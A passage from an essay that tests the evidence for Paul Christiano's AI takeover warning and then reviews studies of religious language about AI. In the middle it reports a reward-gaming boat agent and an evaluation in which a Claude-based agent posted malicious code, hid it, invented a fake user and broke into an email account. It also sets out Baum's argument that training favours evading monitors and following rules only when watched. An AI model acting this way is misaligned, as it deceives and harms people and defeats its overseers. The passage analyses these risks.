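Christiano shares only the nearness of the event, and the date of an event is something that evidence can bear on.

The evidence is strongest for the first four steps. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. Samuel would have recognised the problem, since his checkers program would have learned to lose if he had reversed one sign.

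Christiano's example is more serious than going round in circles, because it involved deceiving people. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the code's maintainers got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, invented a second user to take its side, and broke into a maintainer's email. This shows that a model can treat people as obstacles, but not that reward training was the cause, because the model had also learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people often do such things.

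Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a theoretical reason to suspect the rewards. Baum considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more reward on average, training favours breaking it.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for success and loses 20 if it is caught breaking the rules. It succeeds half the time if it keeps the rules and nine times in ten if it breaks them. Keeping the rules earns 5 points on average, while breaking them earns 9 points minus 20 times the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 30 per cent, breaking the rules earns only 3 points, so the agent does better by keeping them. If the agent then learns to avoid the monitor and the chance falls to 10 per cent, breaking the rules earns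 7 points. These figures are invented, but they show how more training can make a system less safe, which is one of Baum's main conclusions. A bigger penalty or a better monitor moves the threshold at which breaking the rules becomes the better choice, but doesn't remove it.

Baum also expects that an agent able to tell safety training from ordinary tasks could learn to follow the rules only during safety training. All of this is inferred from incentives, so it can show what training favours but not how often models behave that way. Comparing the same model before and after reward training would give better evidence. If deception became more common, especially where graders could not see it, the fourth step would be well supported. If it stayed the same, human writing would seem the more likely source.

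The last two steps are forecasts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano points to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. These results are good evidence that models are becoming much more capable, but they don't establish that people will fail to control the models. Christiano thinks that fixing the ways models game their rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He also thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*.

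Besides the coin flip, Christiano told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year looks more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly higher than 10 per cent if developers go full speed ahead. These figures are consistent, since a 50 per cent risk spread evenly over three years is about 21 per cent a year, which is significantly more than 10. But they are still one person's judgement, and nobody can derive them from the boat or from Baum's inequality. If the ancestry of these ideas counts against any part of the warning, it counts against these estimates, because a listener has to rely on Christiano's judgement, and a lifetime among stories about the end of the world could conceivably affect that. A career spent working on the problem could affect it too, but neither influence is a reason to put the risk at zero.

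Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano's picture is close to the one he might have given in 2016, apart from the timing. Mowshowitz says that progress has been faster than even the people who expected it to be fast had predicted, so the date has moved earlier in response to events. A critic could still compare this to a religious creed, since believers also keep the doctrine and change the date when a prophecy fails, but they postpone it because the predicted event did not happen.

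### Blessings, metaphors and hidden words

Researchers have also begun to study religious language about AI among the general public, which is a separate matter from whether any argument about AI is sound. Singler's *Blessed by the Algorithm* (2020) examined a small collection of tweets containing that phrase. People used it when a social media platform had shown their work to a large audience, when an app had offered them good jobs, or, in one case, when they got an empty row on a long flight. Singler takes the phrase as a sign that people think of AI in an implicitly religious way. Some of them surely just meant that they had been lucky, much as people say "bless you" after a sneeze without meaning anything religious. Because she chose the tweets for containing the phrase, they also can't show how common such language is.

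A much larger study avoids that problem by letting people choose their own words. In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng, Angela Lee and colleagues asked a nationally representative American sample for a metaphor for AI, and collected more than 12,000 responses over 12 months. They grouped the answers into 20 dominant metaphors and scored them for warmth, competence and human-likeness. Over the year, warmth rose by 41 per cent and human-likeness by 34 per cent. They did not score the metaphors for divinity, but a shift towards Otto's "wholly other" would presumably have made human-likeness fall.

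The most direct experiments are in *God-like Robots* (2020), by Nicolas Spatola and Karolina Urbanska. Spatola and Urbanska first asked people about their positive and negative attitudes to various beings, and found that AI and robots grouped with divine beings, while humans grouped with animals. In a second experiment, they flashed a word too briefly for people to notice it, then asked whether a string of letters was a real word. After a hidden word for a divine or an artificial being, people recognised religious words faster than neutral ones. This suggests that some people connect AI with the divine, perhaps because both seem powerful and hard to understand. Such a connection does not amount to worship, and neither does the awe at computers recorded in early surveys.

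None of this can show that anyone's ideas come from what Wiener wrote in 1964. A person who feels blessed by an algorithm got the word "blessed" from religion, or from other people who use it loosely, and has probably never heard of *God and Golem, Inc.* The experiments show a present association but not its origin, and their results would be the same if Wiener had written only about mathematics. Their participants were also members of the public, not people who write about AI risk. Even if a count of religious words in every article on computers since 1946 found gods and devils throughout, the question would stay open, because writers could have taken them from the Bible as easily as from earlier articles.
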